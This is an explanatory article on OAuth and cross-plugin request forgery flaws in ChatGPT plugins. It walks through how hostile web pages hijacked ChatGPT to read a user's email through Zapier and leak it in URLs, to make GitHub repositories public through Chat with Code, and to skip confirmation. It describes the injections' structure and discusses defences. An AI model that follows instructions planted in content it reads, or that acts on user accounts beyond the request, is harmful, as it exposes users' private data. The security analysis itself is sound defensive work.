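# OAuth, account-linking and cross-plugin request forgery flaws in ChatGPT plugins and GPT actions

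## Plugins, GPT actions and how OAuth links accounts

ChatGPT plugins were outside services that ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, could call during a conversation. OpenAI offered them from March 2023 and shut them down in spring 2024. A plugin might look up flights, query a database or search someone's email. Before a plugin could access personal data, the user had to link an account, usually through OAuth, the standard protocol that lets a person give one service access to their account at another without sharing a password.

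Researchers found attacks that exploited how ChatGPT called plugins and how it gained access to users' accounts. In 2023, one researcher published a web page whose text made ChatGPT read a user's email through a plugin. In 2024, Salt Labs, the research arm of Salt Security, disclosed OAuth flaws that let an attacker install a plugin on someone else's ChatGPT account or take over an account linked to a plugin.

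### The parts of a plugin

The maker of a plugin supplied a manifest, a description of an API, and a server. (An API is a set of addresses at which one program can ask another for data or tell it to do something.)

The manifest was a short file of metadata. OpenAI's launch announcement, *ChatGPT plugins*, includes one for a made-up to-do manager. It gives the name and description in two versions, one for people and one for the model. The model's description reads, in full, "An app for managing a user's TODOs". The file also gives the address of the API description and has an `auth` field for how users log in, set to "none" in this example.

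The API description listed the server's endpoints (the addresses ChatGPT could call) and the data each one expected. *LLM Platform Security* (Iqbal, Kohno and Roesner, 2023) reproduces part of the API description for Kayak, a travel search site. It includes a one-line English summary of the flight-search endpoint and English explanations of the data fields. According to the note on the `origin` field, Kayak will approximate the departure point if the request omits it.

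The server carried out the requests. It ran on the developer's own machines, so OpenAI could see what the server received and returned, but not its code.

The interface between ChatGPT and a plugin was therefore mostly ordinary prose. In conventional software, a programmer decides in advance which call to make and when. With plugins, the model made that choice based on a few sentences written by a third-party developer, and Iqbal and colleagues point out that it could interpret them too broadly or too narrowly.

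### How the model called a plugin

Users installed plugins from a store inside ChatGPT and chose which ones to enable for a conversation, up to three at a time according to Rickard's *The ChatGPT Plugin Specification*. ChatGPT then added the enabled plugins' documentation to the conversation context, the text the model uses to produce a reply.

Suppose the user had enabled Kayak and asked for a flight from Boston to Lisbon on 3 May. The model first used the plugin's description to determine whether the request needed a plugin. It then picked an endpoint based on the endpoints' one-line summaries and filled in the data fields from the user's request. ChatGPT could also send information the user had not typed, such as the user's country and state. Kayak's server ran the search and returned the results to ChatGPT, where the model turned them into an answer. The user rarely interacted with the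 plugin directly, with a few exceptions such as logging in at the plugin's own site.

Plugin results went into the same conversation as everything else. A day after the launch, *I built a ChatGPT plugin to answer questions about data* (Willison, 2023) described plugins as a way to call outside APIs and use their responses for further answers in the current conversation. The attraction was that one plugin could find a restaurant and another could put the booking in a calendar, with the model carrying the details across. But text from a plugin's server or a web page also sat next to the user's instructions when the model selected what to call next.

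OpenAI reported in the announcement that, before the launch, its red-teamers (testers who attack a system to find its weaknesses) had found that plugins without safeguards could perform "sophisticated prompt injection" and send fraudulent email. The company restricted its own web-browsing plugin to GET requests, which fetch pages, so that it could not submit forms. It reviewed third-party plugins before listing them, allowed each to communicate only with its own root domain, and required makers to add a confirmation step for requests that might alter a user's data. Iqbal and colleagues judged these measures insufficient and cited anecdotal evidence, and the experience of some developers, that OpenAI did not fully enforce them.

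### From plugins to GPT actions and connectors

OpenAI has since replaced the feature more than once. The dates below come from OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, except for the two shutdown dates in 2024, which come from *Plugin Store and New Chats With Plugins*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum. Zapier, whose plugin connected ChatGPT to thousands of other services, gave its customers the same two dates.

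| Date | Change |
| --- | --- |
| 23 March 2023 | OpenAI announces plugins and opens a waitlist |
| 12 May 2023 | Plugins start to reach all subscribers to ChatGPT Plus, as a beta |
| 6 November 2023 | OpenAI introduces custom GPTs |
| 10 January 2024 | The GPT Store opens |
| 19 March 2024 | Users can no longer install plugins or start conversations with them |
| 9 April 2024 | Existing plugin conversations end |
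| 8 May 2025 | OpenAI announces a GitHub connector for ChatGPT's deep research feature |
| 4 June 2025 | More connectors, including Gmail and Outlook, enter beta for deep research |
| 18 December 2025 | OpenAI renames connectors "apps" |
| 9 July 2026 | A Plugin Directory replaces the directory of apps |

A custom GPT is a version of ChatGPT that someone has configured for a purpose, with its own instructions and reference files. A GPT action is a call from such a GPT to an outside API that the builder defines. Iqbal and colleagues note that actions follow a structure similar to that of plugins, so the basic design remained in use after the plugin store closed. The visible difference is that users added plugins to an ordinary conversation, while an action belongs to one particular GPT.

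Connectors came later and focused more on the user's own accounts. According to OpenAI's *Connected apps in ChatGPT*, the user now selects a service such as Google Drive or Slack, signs in there and reviews the permissions. ChatGPT can then search the account and, with some apps, change things in it.

OpenAI is now retiring custom GPTs too. Its *GPTs in ChatGPT* sets 11 December 2026 as the standard retirement date for affected Enterprise workspaces, with 11 February 2027 for some others, and directs builders to "plugins". According to OpenAI's *Plugins in ChatGPT*, a plugin is now a package that can combine written instructions with one or more connected apps. The plugins that researchers attacked in 2023 and 2024 were the original kind, each with a manifest and a server.

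### Linking an account, step by step

Codebarn, a hypothetical code-hosting company, offers a ChatGPT plugin that can read and edit its customers' code. Dana has accounts at Codebarn and ChatGPT and wants to connect them.

In OAuth terms, ChatGPT is the client, the party that receives access. Codebarn runs the authorization server, which asks Dana for consent and issues the credentials. *OAuth ChatGPT聊天插件认证*, a Chinese-language copy of OpenAI's documentation for plugin makers, describes the setup the two companies must complete before Dana can link an account. Codebarn's developers give OpenAI a client ID and a client secret, which ChatGPT later uses to identify itself to Codebarn. They also put two confusingly named addresses in the manifest. The `client_url` is the page where the user gives consent. The `authorization_url` is the address that OpenAI calls to obtain an access token, as a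 user explains in *OAuth via different website*, a thread on OpenAI's forum.

*Universal Cross-app Attacks*, by Luo, Wang and colleagues, divides the linking process into eight steps. The example below follows Dana through them with invented values. Real values are longer, and real addresses begin with "https".

1. Dana, logged in to ChatGPT, installs the Codebarn plugin and presses the button to sign in with Codebarn.
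2. ChatGPT looks up the addresses that Codebarn registered. It generates a fresh random value, the state `s-7Kq2`, records that this value belongs to Dana's session, and directs her browser to Codebarn's authorization server.
3. Dana's browser opens Codebarn's consent page. The link contains ChatGPT's client ID, the state `s-7Kq2`, and a redirect_uri, `chat.example/aip/plugin-4471/callback`, which is the address where ChatGPT expects the answer. Dana logs in to Codebarn and agrees.
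4. Codebarn's authorization server creates an authorization code, `c-81fd`. It replies to the browser with a redirect to the redirect_uri, and attaches the code and the unchanged state.
5. The browser follows the redirect and so delivers `c-81fd` and `s-7Kq2` to ChatGPT.
6. ChatGPT's server contacts Codebarn's server directly. It sends the code, the client ID, the client secret and the redirect_uri once more.
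7. Codebarn's server returns an access token, `t-93ae`. ChatGPT stores it with Dana's ChatGPT account.
8. From then on, whenever Dana asks for something that involves her code, ChatGPT calls the Codebarn plugin and attaches `t-93ae` to the request.

Using a code keeps the token out of Dana's browser. Everything in steps 3 to 5 travels inside web addresses in that browser, where it can end up in a history or a log. The browser therefore carries a short-lived code, which gives no access until ChatGPT exchanges it, along with the client secret, for the token. The token then passes directly from one server to another.

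Codebarn's server treats any request that carries `t-93ae` as Dana's, so anyone who has the token can use it without her. Luo and colleagues observe that services on platforms of this kind most often grant full permissions, which makes stealing the authorization practically the same as taking over the account. With full permissions on an email account, for example, an attacker can read, send and delete messages without knowing the password.

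### Two checks

An attacker can start linking his own account, stop halfway, edit the web address on his screen and email it to Dana. OAuth relies on two comparisons to make such links useless.

The authorization server makes one of these checks at step 4. Before it issues a code, it must compare the redirect_uri in the request with the address the client registered. Without this check, an attacker can send Dana a step 3 link with his own server as the redirect_uri, and Codebarn will deliver her code to him.

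The client makes the other check between steps 5 and 6. ChatGPT must compare the returned state with the one it recorded for the session of the user whose browser delivers it. Without this check, an attacker can carry out steps 1 to 4 with his own Codebarn account and send Dana the step 5 link. Opening it links her ChatGPT account to his Codebarn account.

In the second case, the attacker gives Dana access to his own Codebarn account, but she doesn't know that it is his. If she asks ChatGPT to save a private project to Codebarn, the project goes to the attacker's account, where he can read it.

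Neither check makes up for the absence of the other. Take the stolen code. The attacker lacks ChatGPT's client secret, so he can't exchange the code himself, but he can get ChatGPT to do it. He begins to link the plugin to his own ChatGPT account, and at step 5 he delivers Dana's code in place of his. The state matches, because it really is the state from his session. ChatGPT then exchanges the code and files a token for Dana's Codebarn account under the attacker's name. (The redirect_uri that ChatGPT sends again at step 6 gives Codebarn a second chance to notice that something is off, though a server that skipped the comparison at step 4 may well skip it here.)

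The *OAuth ChatGPT聊天插件认证* page lists the state parameter as a requirement for plugin makers and specifies that the login fails if the returned value differs from the original or has expired.

### Who runs the authorization server

"Sign in with Google" on a smaller site also uses OAuth, but the roles are the reverse of those in plugins and GPT actions. Google, a large company with a security team, runs the authorization server, and the smaller sites are the clients. Google does not assume that any of the thousands of sites requesting access can be trusted. If one is malicious, the authorization server is still run by a trustworthy company.

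With plugins the large company was the client. OpenAI ran the side that collected tokens, and the authorization servers belonged to whoever had something to offer ChatGPT's users. Luo and colleagues call this a role reversal and find it across what they term integration platforms, a group in which they place ChatGPT plugins alongside Amazon Alexa, Google Home and Microsoft Power Automate. (A plugin maker did not have to write an authorization server. The forum user in *OAuth via different website* describes filling in the addresses of an existing service such as Spotify. The choice of server was still the maker's.)

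Because of this reversal, each plugin maker had to do the redirect_uri check that a company like Google normally does, including people who may never have built a login system before. Dana could not tell whether Codebarn had done the check properly, and OpenAI could not fix it for her.

A dishonest plugin maker is a worse problem than a careless one. The platform cannot see inside an authorization server, and Luo and colleagues note that the server's owner can have it behave well while the platform reviews the plugin, then change its behaviour after approval. They add that even the latest OAuth specifications are unclear from such a platform's perspective, which makes mistakes easy. The example with Dana also leaves out that ChatGPT had to deal with many authorization servers and, at step 6, keep track of which one the code had come from.

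OpenAI still uses this arrangement now that the plugin store is gone. In its current developer guide, *Authentication*, ChatGPT is the OAuth client and the developer supplies the authorization server, although the protocol now has more protections.

### Borrowed authority

The attacks on linking and the attacks through the model share an older idea, the confused deputy, which is a program tricked into using its own authority on someone else's behalf. Suppose a compiler may write to a billing file but its users may not. A user who names the billing file as the compiler's output file can get it overwritten, because the compiler has permission to write there and cannot determine on whose behalf it is writing.

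Web browsers can play the same part. Dana's browser holds the cookies that keep her logged in to ChatGPT, and it will generally send them when she follows a link to ChatGPT, no matter who wrote the link. In cross-site request forgery (CSRF), an attacker uses this to make a logged-in user's browser send a request the user did not intend. The step 5 link that ties Dana to the attacker's Codebarn account is an example. The state value defends against it because the attacker can put only his own state in the link, which does not belong to Dana's session.

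After step 8, ChatGPT is also a deputy, and a powerful one because it holds `t-93ae`. Text can confuse it because a language model receives the user's request, the plugin documentation and the contents of a web page as one stretch of text, and cannot reliably distinguish instructions from material it should only read. In indirect prompt injection, an attacker exploits this by hiding instructions in content that the model will read, and the model follows them.

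Suppose Dana asks ChatGPT to summarise a web page that contains an instruction to open her private projects at Codebarn and copy out the passwords in them. If the model complies, it calls the Codebarn plugin with her token. This is called cross-plugin request forgery: content from one source makes the model call a different plugin with the user's authority. The 2023 web page that gained access to a user's email worked this way.

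OAuth does not prevent the attack at this point. Dana consented at step 3, the redirect_uri and state both matched, and the token is genuine, so Codebarn's server receives a valid request from ChatGPT. A confirmation prompt could still have stopped the call, but OpenAI had left those prompts to plugin developers. The requirement that Iqbal and colleagues describe covered requests that might alter a user's data, which does not include reading private code or email.

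## The web page that read a user's email through Zapier

In May 2023 Johann Rehberger, a security researcher who writes the blog Embrace the Red, showed that a web page could make ChatGPT read a user's email and pass a summary to a stranger. The user only had to ask ChatGPT to visit the page. The attack used two plugins: WebPilot, which fetched web pages, and Zapier, which had access to the user's email.

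### A search for flights

Rehberger first tested the idea harmlessly, by putting a request for a flight search on a web page and having ChatGPT open it. ChatGPT read the page and used Expedia's plugin to search for flights, without further input from the user. *ChatGPT Plugins: Data Exfiltration via Images & Cross Plugin Request Forgery* described this as a variant of cross-site request forgery and suggested the name now in use, cross-plugin request forgery.

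Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT Plugins Open Security Holes From PDFs, Websites and More* reports that a writer for a technology news site repeated the experiment. The writer copied one of the site's own articles, added a request for flights from Seattle to Hawaii at the end, and asked ChatGPT to summarise the copy. ChatGPT summarised it correctly, then started planning a trip. It told the writer "You mentioned that you want to find" a flight and called Expedia, which returned three flights with booking links. The model had treated a sentence on the web page as the user's own request.

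Expedia's plugin booked nothing, since the user would still have had to follow a link and pay. According to the article, injections of this kind often fail, and the model might follow them only half the time or less. The attack is still a threat if the attacker's page has many visitors, because failed attempts do the attacker no harm.

MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, includes the Expedia call. PromptRiskDB's *ChatGPT Conversation Exfiltration*, a copy of the entry, lists it as privilege escalation, which means gaining powers that were not granted. The term applies even to a flight search, because a web page should not be able to operate a user's plugins. The next plugin Rehberger tried could do far more than search for flights.

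### The chain from WebPilot to Zapier and back

Rehberger wanted a plugin that could act as the user and found Zapier's, which could read email and work with Google Drive, Slack and many other services. On 19 May 2023 he posted a screenshot of the exploit on Twitter. In *Let ChatGPT visit a website and have your email stolen*, Willison called it the first working proof of concept he had seen of prompt injection stealing private data through ChatGPT plugins. Rehberger withheld the injected text at first, then published it in Embrace the Red's *ChatGPT Plugin Exploit Explained* with an account of Zapier's fix.

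Suppose Dana has both plugins enabled and has given Zapier access to her Gmail account, where the latest message is from her landlord. The attack runs as follows, with some details invented.

1. The attacker puts instructions for ChatGPT on a web page.
2. Dana gives ChatGPT the address of the page and asks for a summary. ChatGPT calls WebPilot, which fetches the page and returns its text, including the instructions.
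3. ChatGPT follows the instructions and asks the Zapier plugin for Dana's latest email. The request carries Dana's access token, so Zapier fetches the message and returns it.
4. ChatGPT condenses the email to about 20 words and URL-encodes them, which means replacing characters that a web address cannot contain. "Landlord will visit on Tuesday" becomes `Landlord%20will%20visit%20on%20Tuesday`.
5. ChatGPT attaches this to an address the attacker controls, giving `collector.example/?q=Landlord%20will%20visit%20on%20Tuesday`.
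6. ChatGPT calls WebPilot a second time to open that address. The attacker's server receives the request, and the summary is in it.

The attacker's server doesn't have to send anything useful back. By the time it can answer, the attacker already has the summary.

In the steps and injected text that Rehberger published in 2023, the exploit reads the user's email and sends the data out in a web request, without sending any email. *Trust No AI* (Rehberger, 2024) can suggest otherwise, because it says that the exploit could steal a user's email and that the fix was to ask for confirmation "before sending an email". Zapier did let users give ChatGPT the power to send Gmail messages, so an attacker might have tried sending email too.

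Rehberger's chain extracted only a short summary of one message and did not take over any accounts. Thacker, another security researcher, pointed out soon afterwards that someone who can read a person's email can often get into their other accounts by requesting a password reset and reading the message that arrives. This danger is real, but the write-up's sample injection for it is, by Thacker's own description, a simplified example that doesn't work.

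### What each part of the injected text was for

The injected text was a few lines of ordinary English. Rehberger wrote it to work in the middle of a normal web page, because people other than a page's owner, such as commenters, can add text to it. Thacker imagines advertisers placing instructions in adverts that appear on millions of pages.

It opened with a line in capitals announcing new and important instructions, which was Rehberger's usual way of getting the model to act on what followed rather than read it as more of the page.

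Rehberger next instructed the model, several times, to print nothing. Dana had asked about the page, so the model would normally have described it, and he wanted to keep that description out of the reply. The one exception was a short message, in place of the page's title, saying that the injection had worked and that ChatGPT was now reading the user's email. He included it for people watching the demonstration, and a real attacker would leave it out.

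The next instructions were to find the latest email, summarise it, encode the summary, add it to a URL and load that URL. As Rehberger lists them, these instructions name neither Zapier nor WebPilot. ChatGPT picked the plugins itself, as it would have done if Dana had asked for her email. An attacker could therefore write instructions for "email" without knowing which email plugin a visitor used, provided that the model matched the instructions to that plugin.

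ChatGPT sometimes asked the user for confirmation before acting, which would have given Dana a chance to refuse. The text therefore ended by stating that there was no need to ask permission, and gave a pleasant user experience as the reason. This worked because the model controlled whether ChatGPT asked, and a model that follows instructions from a web page can also follow one to skip the confirmation.

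The instruction to keep quiet worked less well. In the screenshot, ChatGPT said it would find the latest email, summarise it, add the summary to a URL and load it. Willison worked out much of the attack from that output alone, before Rehberger had released the text. An attentive user might have understood it too, but ChatGPT went ahead without waiting for a reply.

### Two plugins that worked as designed

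WebPilot was designed to fetch the page at whatever address ChatGPT gave it, and it did so correctly both times. Zapier was designed to act on accounts the user had connected.

Asplund's *Mike Knoop, co-founder of Zapier, on Zapier's LLM-powered future* explains in some detail how Zapier did that. When installing the plugin, the user approved ChatGPT's access and then picked the actions it could use. After that, a call only had to contain a plain-text instruction, such as Knoop's example of a request to find the latest email from Jan. A language model at Zapier turned the instruction into a proper Gmail request. Zapier signed the request with the user's stored credentials, then shortened the reply so that another model could easily process it.

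Knoop said that most uses still needed a human in the loop, meaning a person who keeps control of what the system does. In this design, the user exercised most of that control during setup, when they could, for instance, fix the Slack channel for messages or allow ChatGPT to draft emails but not send them. Zapier's interface could also show a preview of an action before running it. But once a user allowed ChatGPT to search their email, that permission applied to every later conversation, including any in which ChatGPT read a hostile page.

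ChatGPT also worked roughly as OpenAI had built it to, using the output of one plugin in a call to another. The problem came from combining these plugins in one conversation. WebPilot brought in text written by a stranger, Zapier supplied private data, and WebPilot could then send that data out. Without Zapier, the page could still have tampered with the conversation, but it could not have read the user's email.

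OpenAI's launch safeguards did not cover this combination. The company had limited its own browsing plugin to GET requests, but the attack needs only a GET request because the stolen text is part of the URL. The rule that kept each plugin to its own root domain governed only which server ChatGPT contacted, so ChatGPT could contact WebPilot's server on WebPilot's domain, and that server was built to visit other people's sites.

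OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security guidance, would partly blame the plugin for this. Its *LLM07* lists it as a vulnerability when a plugin treats everything the model sends as the user's own words and acts without further authorisation. Zapier's plugin fits that description. But Zapier received a valid token and a sentence of English, and nothing in either showed whether Dana or a web page had prompted the request. ChatGPT had more evidence, since it had just loaded a page from an unknown site. Rehberger said that ChatGPT should assume plugin output may be hostile, and that plugins should not blindly trust calls from ChatGPT. He also asked for a written security contract setting out who was responsible for what. He thought plugin developers had little or no guidance on this at the time.

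### How it differs from forgery in a browser

Cross-plugin request forgery takes its name from CSRF, and both attacks begin in much the same way, with the attacker using the user's authority. MDN's *Cross-site request forgery (CSRF)*, a reference page for web developers, gives the example of a hidden form on the attacker's page that makes a logged-in bank customer's browser request a transfer.

The second half is different. In a browser, the bank's reply goes to the customer, and the attacker doesn't get to see it. An attacker could make the browser request a bank statement, but would gain nothing by it. For this reason, OWASP's *Cross Site Request Forgery (CSRF)* says that such attacks aim at requests that change something, such as a payment or a new password. (Links like the one that ties Dana to the attacker's Codebarn account are an exception.)

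ChatGPT has no such separation. Zapier's reply goes into the same conversation as the attacker's instructions, which can include what to do with it. In Embrace the Red's *OpenAI Removes the "Chat with Code" Plugin From Store*, Rehberger says the difference from browser CSRF is that reading data is dangerous too, because ChatGPT offers several ways to get the data out.

WebPilot was one of them. Another attack needed no second plugin call. ChatGPT displayed images from any address in its reply, so injected text could make the model write an image address that ended in a summary of the conversation. When ChatGPT loaded the image, it sent the summary to the attacker. Rehberger reported this to OpenAI on 9 April 2023, and OpenAI eventually told him that this was a feature and that it planned no changes. The company later added a check on such addresses, but by Rehberger's account the check was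 incomplete and left the mobile apps exposed.

The difference affects which calls need protection. Web developers have long treated reading as fairly safe and concentrated on requests that change things, which is sensible in a browser. OpenAI's early confirmation rule also covered only requests that change things, so it left out the email search that did the damage.

The standard browser defences don't work here either. One is the CSRF token, an unpredictable value that a site puts in its own pages and checks for in each request. The attacker's page can't read the token, so it can't forge a valid request. Another is a set of headers in which the browser indicates whether a request came from a different site. Both depend on the browser isolating pages from each other and tracking which page started each request. A ChatGPT conversation held no reliable record of which sentence had led to which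 call. If Zapier had put a secret value in the conversation, the model could have read it, and injected instructions could have made the model use it.

### Zapier's confirmation

Zapier responded quickly, and Rehberger praised the company for it. Zapier added a confirmation step that users had to complete while logged in to its service. A developer who had seen the new step said that users went to Zapier's website and approved each request there.

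The fix would have been nearly useless without the login requirement. If Zapier had replied to the email request with a link in the chat and run the search as soon as anything opened that link, the attacker could have added an instruction to open any confirmation link that appeared. The link would have been text in the conversation, so ChatGPT would have passed it to WebPilot. OWASP similarly warns that splitting a transaction into several steps does not protect against browser CSRF if the attacker can predict each step.

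Requiring a login stops the attack because ChatGPT doesn't have Dana's login. Her browser holds the cookie that identifies her to Zapier. WebPilot's server doesn't have that cookie, so if WebPilot opens the link, Zapier has no evidence that Dana agreed to anything. The approval has to come from outside the conversation, where the injected text can't reach.

Zapier's confirmation step also applied to actions that read data. According to Zapier's *Use AI actions within an AI app*, which documents a later version of the same service, the AI app can use the results only after the user opens a preview, checks or edits each field and presses a button to run the action. An email search would therefore stop at the preview, before ChatGPT had seen the message.

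The confirmation still relied on the user to notice that something was wrong. A request to search Dana's email would look odd if she had asked only for a summary of a web page, but it might look normal if she had been working on her email in the same conversation. The preview showed what Zapier was about to do, but not what ChatGPT would do with the result. The second WebPilot call, which sent the data to the attacker, required no confirmation.

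### The argument over asking the user

Rehberger thought that OpenAI should solve the problem for all plugins, so that each developer wouldn't have to. When he posted the screenshot, he asked why there was no human in the loop, and said that one would "mitigate the CPRF at least". This would be only a partial fix. A confirmation can stop the forged call, but the model will still have followed an attacker's instructions, and the attacker may find another way to misuse it.

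He also wrote that, by default, one plugin should not be able to call another, especially when the second handles personal data or acts as the user. He said the user should see which plugin ChatGPT was about to call and what data it would send, and perhaps be able to edit the data first. Showing the data would have covered the gap in Zapier's fix, because Dana would have seen that her landlord's message was about to be sent to `collector.example`.

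He also suggested isolation, citing a design by Willison in which one language model can call tools but never reads untrusted text, while a second reads that text but has no tools. In Dana's case, the second model would read the web page and be unable to follow an instruction there to fetch her email. Of all the proposals, this one depends least on Dana's attention. It also removes some of what made plugins appealing, since the model that can act can no longer read a page and decide what to do next.

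Developers had a more immediate objection, that confirmations made their products worse. In *How to avoid Cross Plugin Request Forgery*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, Saif wrote as a developer concerned with Email by Nylas, another plugin with access to people's mail. Saif's security team had passed on an article about the attack. Saif knew about Zapier's approval step but felt that it made the experience worse, and asked whether anyone had found a middle ground. Nobody offered one, and the first reply suggested looking at OpenAI's careers page. Another forum member wrote that if easy solutions existed, people would already be using them, and mentioned a commercial product that tries to detect prompt injection.

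Some of Zapier's customers agreed with Saif. One who was using the plugin to update customer records asked in *ChatGPT without review confirm action* how to remove the confirmation prompt, because it interrupted the work. Wojciech (2025) made the same complaint in *Zapier AI Actions in ChatGPT*, more than two years after the attack. Wojciech wanted to talk to an assistant while driving, when it is hard to press a button for every action.

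These few forum posts don't show how most users felt, but they point to a conflict in the product. Knoop told Asplund that people use Zapier because they want it "to work while they sleep", which it can't do if it needs their approval.

Zapier partly relented. According to its help page, quoted in a reply to Wojciech, previews are on by default, but users of some AI apps can turn them off. In custom GPTs, they are off unless the user turns them on. Wojciech had already turned them off and was still getting a confirmation message in ChatGPT.

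Rehberger later proposed something closer to the middle ground that Saif wanted. In Embrace the Red's *Automatic Tool Invocation when Browsing with ChatGPT*, written a year after his first proposals, he recommends that ChatGPT stop calling sensitive tools automatically once untrusted data has entered the conversation. The system would label text by its source and keep track of it. Under this rule, ChatGPT could fetch Dana's email without checking with her until it opened a web page. It would probably have to check more often than that, because emails and customer records are full of text that other people wrote, and a strict version of the rule would apply from the first message ChatGPT read. Rehberger adds that a model might still call a tool at random, with no attacker involved.

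OpenAI acknowledged the problem in 2023. When it introduced function calling, which lets developers connect its models to their own tools, it warned that a proof-of-concept exploit had shown how untrusted output from a tool could make a model take unintended actions, according to *OpenAI introduces function calling for GPT-4*. OpenAI credited nobody for the exploit, so Rehberger wondered in Embrace the Red's *Plugin Vulnerabilities* whether it was his. For plugins, OpenAI made a rule instead of changing ChatGPT itself. It would refuse to list any plugin that took actions without the user's confirmation. Developers had to build the confirmation step themselves, and Rehberger soon found a plugin in the store that lacked one, Chat with Code, which had access to users' GitHub accounts.

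## Chat with Code and the wider plugin store

Chat with Code let ChatGPT work with a user's code repositories on GitHub. Rehberger found the plugin in 2023 while checking whether other plugins in OpenAI's store shared Zapier's problem. He showed that a web page could make ChatGPT publish all of a user's private code.

### From 445 plugins to 51

Rehberger downloaded metadata from ChatGPT for all 445 plugins approved at the time and found that 51 supported OAuth.

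Embrace the Red's post on Chat with Code explains that he applied the filter because a plugin that uses OAuth probably acts on the user's behalf and may have access to personal data or a company's servers. A forged call to one of the 51 plugins could use the permissions of whoever had linked an account, while a forged call to a weather plugin would only return a forecast.

OpenAI's rules were another reason to look for OAuth. In *This plugin's service doesn't align with ChatGPT's accepted use cases*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, Dariel asked why the company had rejected a video plugin. Another user replied with a list of rules it might have broken, including one that required OAuth for plugins that take actions in the world. Iqbal and colleagues describe a looser version of this rule, which required authentication but not specifically OAuth.

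Over several weeks, Rehberger tried out a few of the 51 and found more that were vulnerable to cross-plugin request forgery. Depending on the plugin, an attacker could access personal information, steal secrets or run code on remote machines. The sample was small and chosen by hand, so we can't use it to estimate how many of the 51 were vulnerable.

### What the web page did

Suppose Dana has linked her GitHub account to Chat with Code and enabled WebPilot. If she asks ChatGPT to open a hostile web page, the attack begins as it did with Zapier, except that ChatGPT calls Chat with Code.

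Rehberger published a fairly harmless page that readers could try at their own risk. It made ChatGPT create a repository called GOT-PWNED in the visitor's GitHub account and open an issue (a bug report or discussion thread) in each of the visitor's private repositories. The issue's title was a question about why this was possible.

His other demonstration made every private repository public. He showed a screenshot of the result but took down the file with the instructions, and released their text only after OpenAI had removed the plugin. In it, he told ChatGPT to play a character who enjoyed making private repositories public, and to keep its replies very short. ChatGPT was to use Chat with Code to make the change, then thank the user and list the affected repositories. He added that there was no need to ask for confirmation, a line also found in the Zapier injection, which did not name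 a plugin to use.

It is odd that a plugin for discussing code could make a repository public. On Hacker News, one commenter linked to the plugin's source code and another quoted the description written for the model. The description covers reading files, modifying code and discussing how to implement things, and gives "create issue" as an example command, but it doesn't mention making a repository public.

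The commenters thought the plugin let ChatGPT choose which GitHub functions to call. One joked that its maker had told ChatGPT to look at Octokit, a software library for calling GitHub, and figure it out. Another called the plugin a blank check. If they read the code correctly, the description was only a loose guide to what the plugin could do, and in practice it could do anything Dana's token allowed.

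Rehberger suspected that an attacker might not need WebPilot. Chat with Code read material from GitHub, where strangers can also post, so the instructions could arrive through the same plugin that carried them out. He was still exploring this when he published. Willison's *GitHub MCP Exploited* reports that Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner later demonstrated this kind of attack on a different product. They put a malicious issue in a public repository. When an AI agent read the issue through GitHub's official connection for AI agents, it leaked information from the user's private repositories.

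### Why changing data is a different harm

The Zapier attack copied information and left the mailbox as it was. The attack on Chat with Code changed the account itself.

The attacker no longer needed a way to get the data out, which had taken up much of the Zapier injection. Once ChatGPT made a repository public, anyone could download its contents from GitHub, however large they were. Filtering the addresses that ChatGPT could contact would not have helped, because ChatGPT contacted only the plugin.

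Dana's code will stay public even if she closes the chat and uninstalls the plugin. She can make it private again once she notices, but she can't recall copies that people made in the meantime. She would also need to replace any passwords she had left in the code.

Some changes are less serious. Dana can delete the GOT-PWNED repository, and an unwanted issue is mostly a nuisance, although her colleagues might reasonably think she wrote it. Changes are also easier to notice than leaks, because a new repository is visible in her account, while an email looks the same after ChatGPT has read it.

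Making a repository public both changes it and leaks its contents, which is why the demonstration was so alarming. Unlike Zapier's email search, this action also clearly fell under OpenAI's requirement to confirm actions that alter data.

### A rule without much enforcement

OpenAI had already adopted its rule against plugins that acted without confirmation when Rehberger wrote about Chat with Code. He welcomed the rule and felt slightly responsible for it. The forum reply to Dariel includes the rule and gives Zapier as the example to follow.

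Chat with Code was in the store even though it changed repositories without the user's confirmation. Rehberger concluded that OpenAI was not really enforcing its review process. One plugin is weak evidence for that, particularly as OpenAI could have approved it before adopting the rule.

Iqbal and colleagues, who cite Rehberger's post, found other breaches of OpenAI's rules, some of which a reviewer could have spotted just by reading. OpenAI required correct grammar in a plugin's description, yet the description of a plugin called SEO misspelled "this". It prohibited developers from charging for plugins, but according to PlaylistAI's own description for the model, users might have to pay to continue. OpenAI also banned instructions to ChatGPT in a plugin's responses, which was important because ChatGPT might follow them, but the responses from a plugin called AI Agents had a field named "instructions".

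The researchers also note that OpenAI had assigned a single reviewer to all the published plugins, which would make lapses like these unsurprising. A missing confirmation step was also harder to spot than a spelling mistake, because ChatGPT itself sometimes asked the user before acting. In a short test, a plugin with no confirmation step of its own could have seemed to have one.

Rehberger says in the Embrace the Red post that he had contacted OpenAI about these issues at least four times over several months, with little success or feedback. He also wrote to the makers of individual plugins, but some never answered, and some of the web addresses they had supplied led to missing pages. So many plugins were arriving that he decided he could not keep contacting makers one at a time. He again asked OpenAI to fix the problem in ChatGPT itself and suggested that the store put quality ahead of quantity.

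A Reddit user who had enabled Chat with Code and Link Reader posted a conversation in which ChatGPT had created a GitHub issue without being asked, apparently by accident. The story reached the front page of Hacker News, and a few hours later OpenAI removed Chat with Code from the store because it did not require confirmation, according to Embrace the Red. Rehberger had already published his far more damaging demonstration, so the timing suggests that the publicity prompted the removal, though he does not report how OpenAI reached its decision.

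A commenter on Hacker News found the accident unsurprising, because the plugin's description gave "create issue" as an example. The commenter blamed the interface for leaving the user unaware of what the plugin could do. In the chat where the accident happened, ChatGPT had promised to ask for permission in future. The commenter called this wildly misleading, because the promise could affect only that chat, if it had any effect at all. An enforced confirmation step would have worked in every conversation and caught both the accident and the attack.

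Removing Chat with Code protected the people who used it. Rehberger warned that other plugins were still vulnerable.

### A study of 268 plugins

While Rehberger was looking for plugins that a web page could hijack, Iqbal and colleagues were studying the broader problem of how plugins, users and ChatGPT could harm one another.

The three researchers started with attacks that earlier research had found on websites, phones and smart-home devices, and kept those that fitted what each party in the plugin system could do. To find new attacks, they drew attack trees, which begin with an attacker's goal and branch into ways of reaching it. They then grouped the attacks by goal and by the parties involved, such as a plugin and a user or two plugins, and revised this taxonomy over two months.

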